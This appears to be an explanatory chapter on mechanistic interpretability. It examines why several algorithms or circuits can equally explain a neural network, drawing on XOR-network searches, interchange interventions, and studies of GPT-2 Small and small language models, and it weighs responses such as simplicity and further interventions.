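On a small enough task, a researcher can test every pair of base and source inputs, so no failure can be missed because an input wasn't tested. Even so, more than one algorithm can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched tiny networks exhaustively and almost always found several explanations that passed.

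### An exhaustive search in tiny networks

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has only four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

One search, called circuit-first, lists every part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly after the rest is deleted, then tries to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND. A label is acceptable if some threshold splits the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's outputs. The other search, called algorithm-first, starts from a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and tries every group of neurons as the site for each intermediate step. It keeps a mapping only if every variable has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

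| What they counted | Requirement | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Ways to label those circuits with gates | Every label fits the activations | 45,543 |
| Mappings for two formulas | IIA of 1 for every variable | 159 |

Both formulas fitted the network, each in more than one place, so the search did not show which algorithm the network uses or where that algorithm is located.

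Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on many networks trained on XOR and other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

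Changes to training affected the counts less than network size did. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but multiplied the labels per circuit by seven. It did not significantly change the algorithm-first counts. Some untrained networks computed a gate by chance, and these also had several explanations.

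Large networks can't be searched exhaustively, but some have parts small enough to search this way. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with layers of up to 128 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers.

### What the counts include

Some of these explanations are not serious alternatives. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the labels for one circuit and all the perfect mappings, so we can check where the numbers come from.

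Many of the gate labels differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. One neuron in the circuit receives two signals, "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Two of the circuit's 24 labelings differ only at this neuron, which computes "either signal is on" in one and copies the first signal in the other. The two gates give different outputs only if "neither" is on while "not both" is off, which is impossible in an ordinary run. A swap could create this state by taking "not both" from the source (1,1) and keeping "neither" from the base (0,0). The circuit-first search makes no swaps, so it counts both labelings.

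The algorithm-first search does make swaps, but its definition of IIA replaces only one variable at a time. This matters for the formula "A or B, but not both". We call the neurons of the first hidden layer N1, N2 and N3. According to the printed list, N2 carries "not both", and either N1 or N3 can serve as the site for "A or B". These two claims cannot both hold if we also swap two variables at once. The third column of the table gives the input that each neuron's activation comes from.

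| Claim | Swap | N1, N2, N3 after the swap | Output the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 carries "A or B" | Both variables from source (1,0) into base (0,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) | 1 |
| N1 carries "A or B" | Only "A or B" from source (0,0) into base (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) | 0 |

The two swaps leave the layer in the same state, and the later layers receive nothing else, so the network must give the same output both times. At least one claim is therefore false, although both had an IIA of 1 on all 16 pairs. Those pairs cover every input but not every possible intervention.

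*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as statistical estimates, states that whenever some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions to the test can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. So the counts for the XOR networks depend partly on the networks and partly on how few kinds of swap the search used.

### Two algorithms for one function

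Sutter and colleagues studied two algorithms that differ more seriously. The input is three pairs of objects, and a, b and c record whether the first, second and third pairs are equal. The output is

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \;=\; b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c).$$

The two sides are equal by the distributive law, so they agree for all eight combinations of a, b and c. But as algorithms, they have different intermediate variables. The left-hand side computes "a and b" and "b and c", while the right-hand side uses b and "a or c".

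The two algorithms split the computation differently, so replacing one variable's value with its value from another input can make their outputs differ, even though their outputs match on every ordinary input. In the table, T is true and F is false, and the inputs list a, b and c in order.

| Base | Source | Output of both ordinary runs | Copying b, in "b and (a or c)" | Copying "a and b", in "(a and b) or (b and c)" |
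|---|---|---|---|---|
| T F F | F T F | False | True | False |
| T T F | F T T | True | True | False |

For the pair in the top row, the algorithm that uses b takes "a or c" from the base and b from the source. Both are true, so the output becomes True. In the other algorithm, "a and b" and "b and c" are false in both runs, so swapping these variables cannot change the output. The pair in the bottom row can change the output only for the algorithm that computes "a and b".

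This works only if the site is late enough in the network. In an early layer, the network may still hold a, b and c separately whichever algorithm it uses, and copying b there would then give True in both cases.

### What linear and flexible maps recovered

Sutter and colleagues first trained a network with three layers of 24 neurons on inputs and outputs alone. With linear maps, the algorithm that uses b scored higher. The other algorithm's score fell toward 0.5 in the later layers. An idle site scores 0.5 because half of the swaps should change the output. When ten-layer RevNets replaced the linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer.

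Nobody knows which algorithm is right for that network, so the researchers also trained networks to use a particular algorithm. They included swaps in the training examples and adjusted the weights until the networks gave the right outputs after the swaps. They assigned each of the algorithm's two variables its own 12 neurons in the second layer. They then froze the networks and fitted maps for both algorithms. The table gives approximate scores from the second layer.

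| Variables the network was trained to use | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Flexible map, wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | 1.00 | 0.75 | Almost the same as the right one |
| b, "a or c" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With the linear map, a researcher can tell the two algorithms apart in both networks, but only by testing both algorithms. Someone who tested only the wrong one might have mistaken its result of 0.75 for a rough but real match.

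In the first network, the flexible map probably computes "a or c" itself, much as flexible maps seemed to do the equality task for untrained networks. To do this, it needs the second layer to retain some information about a and c. If the layer held only "a and b" and "b and c", the bases T F F and F F F would produce identical activations. The wrong algorithm predicts different outputs for these bases after a swap that makes b true, and no map could produce that difference from identical activations. The extra information could remain because training required correct answers after each swap but did not require the layer to discard everything else.

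In the network with ordinary training, the algorithm with b and "a or c" fit better under linear maps. But with one-layer RevNets, which are only slightly more flexible, the other algorithm scored almost perfectly even when the RevNet was narrow, while the one with b never reached a perfect score in the second layer. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network first stores "a and b" and "b and c" in a linear form and later converts them to a nonlinear one. The linear score for these variables did rise early in training and then fall in the last two layers. They present this explanation only as a hypothesis, and until someone tests it, which algorithm fits this network better depends on the choice of map.

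### Algorithms that no intervention separates

If the variables of two algorithms translate one-to-one into each other at the same sites, every swap in one algorithm is also a swap in the other, and no experiment on these sites can tell the algorithms apart. For example, the XOR formula "A or B, but not both" uses the variables "A or B" and "not both", while the formula "neither 'both' nor 'neither'" uses their negations, "neither" and "both". The search assigned each variable to the same neuron as its negation, so the two formulas differ only in which pattern of activations we call 1.

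Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that interventions also fail if we place no limit on the map, since the map can then supply whatever the network lacks. Sometimes we shouldn't expect only one algorithm to be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions networks trained on modular addition, the kind we do with hours on a clock. Small changes in training can lead such networks to learn quite different algorithms, and one network sometimes runs several imperfect copies in parallel. If two algorithms each contribute to the output, it is a mistake to reject either one.

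### Non-uniqueness as a defect

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several algorithms can fit. Some see it as a defect of the criteria, because if two incompatible algorithms both get a perfect score, the score gives no reason to believe one rather than the other. Even someone who is sure that the network implements only one algorithm still needs evidence to identify it.

The consequences are clearest when someone has to rely on the explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible documents about the same system. He ran 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, varying seven choices such as the search method and how components were removed. Every option came from a published implementation.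 He then used fixed rules to turn the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit into short statements.

About 48% of the statements placed the behavior mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. When the circuit's size was counted as well as its location, two analyses disagreed 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement came from comparing small circuits with large ones, but when Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, they still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behavior agreed hardly more often than chance.

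This is strong evidence that reasonable choices can lead to contradictory reports, at least for one model and one task. It is weaker evidence that many explanations are equally good, because a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and some of these may be poor explanations. Stricter standards for judging each circuit would help with that problem, but not with the XOR network, where every explanation was perfect by the standard used.

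### Non-uniqueness as harmless

Others argue that we need explanations for prediction and control, and that two explanations equally useful for both are both good enough. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. This defence clearly works for the two XOR formulas that differ only by negation.

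Explanations that place a computation in different parts of a network can also all fit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong" non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits with little overlap both preserve a language model's performance on a task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in groups of neurons. He used two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". For each question he chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone, which usually made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

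| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preference | Of these, questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Two explanations that each credit a different set of four neurons may both be true but incomplete. Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so if the whole group's combined effect is at least twice what is needed, two separate parts of it can each be enough. This would explain why separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

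The defence depends on the explanations agreeing about every intervention that somebody may want to make. The two algorithms for the distributive law predict the same ordinary outputs but lead to different edits. To make the network answer True on the base T F F, a researcher can set b to true if the network uses b, but the right edit is to switch on "a and b" if it uses the other algorithm.

### Adding simplicity or other constraints

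A third response is to choose among the explanations that fit. Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can exclude, and they routinely prefer simple ones. Without that preference, a researcher could never favor an ordinary network over one with an untested exception clause. Sutter and colleagues also provide some support with networks they trained to use a known algorithm. Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, whereas flexible maps didn't distinguish the right algorithms from the wrong ones. But training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, so a linear map was bound to find the right algorithm. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would do as well if a network stored its variables in another way.

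Choosing the simplest explanation can also lead to the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input X. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B". The network still works if we delete just one of them. The simplest circuits are therefore A alone and B alone, and we can't use simplicity to choose between them because the two neurons are exactly alike.

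Interventions show that both explanations are incomplete. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output is 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation with only A in the same way. This leaves only the larger explanation, with both neurons, which a rule to prefer the smallest circuit would have rejected.

This suggests trying new interventions first, because they can eliminate explanations on evidence, and using simplicity only to choose among those that remain. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity should always decide even then, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. When the evidence can't narrow the explanations further, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every one that fits.

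For the XOR network with the printed list, such a report would list four fitting formulas out of the 56 tested, with 12 mappings between them. Merging the formulas that differ only by negation leaves two algorithms and six mappings. One algorithm is "A or B, but not both", and the other computes XOR and then needlessly checks "A or B" again. The report should add that the search swapped only one variable at a time, and that swapping variables jointly would remove at least one of the six mappings.
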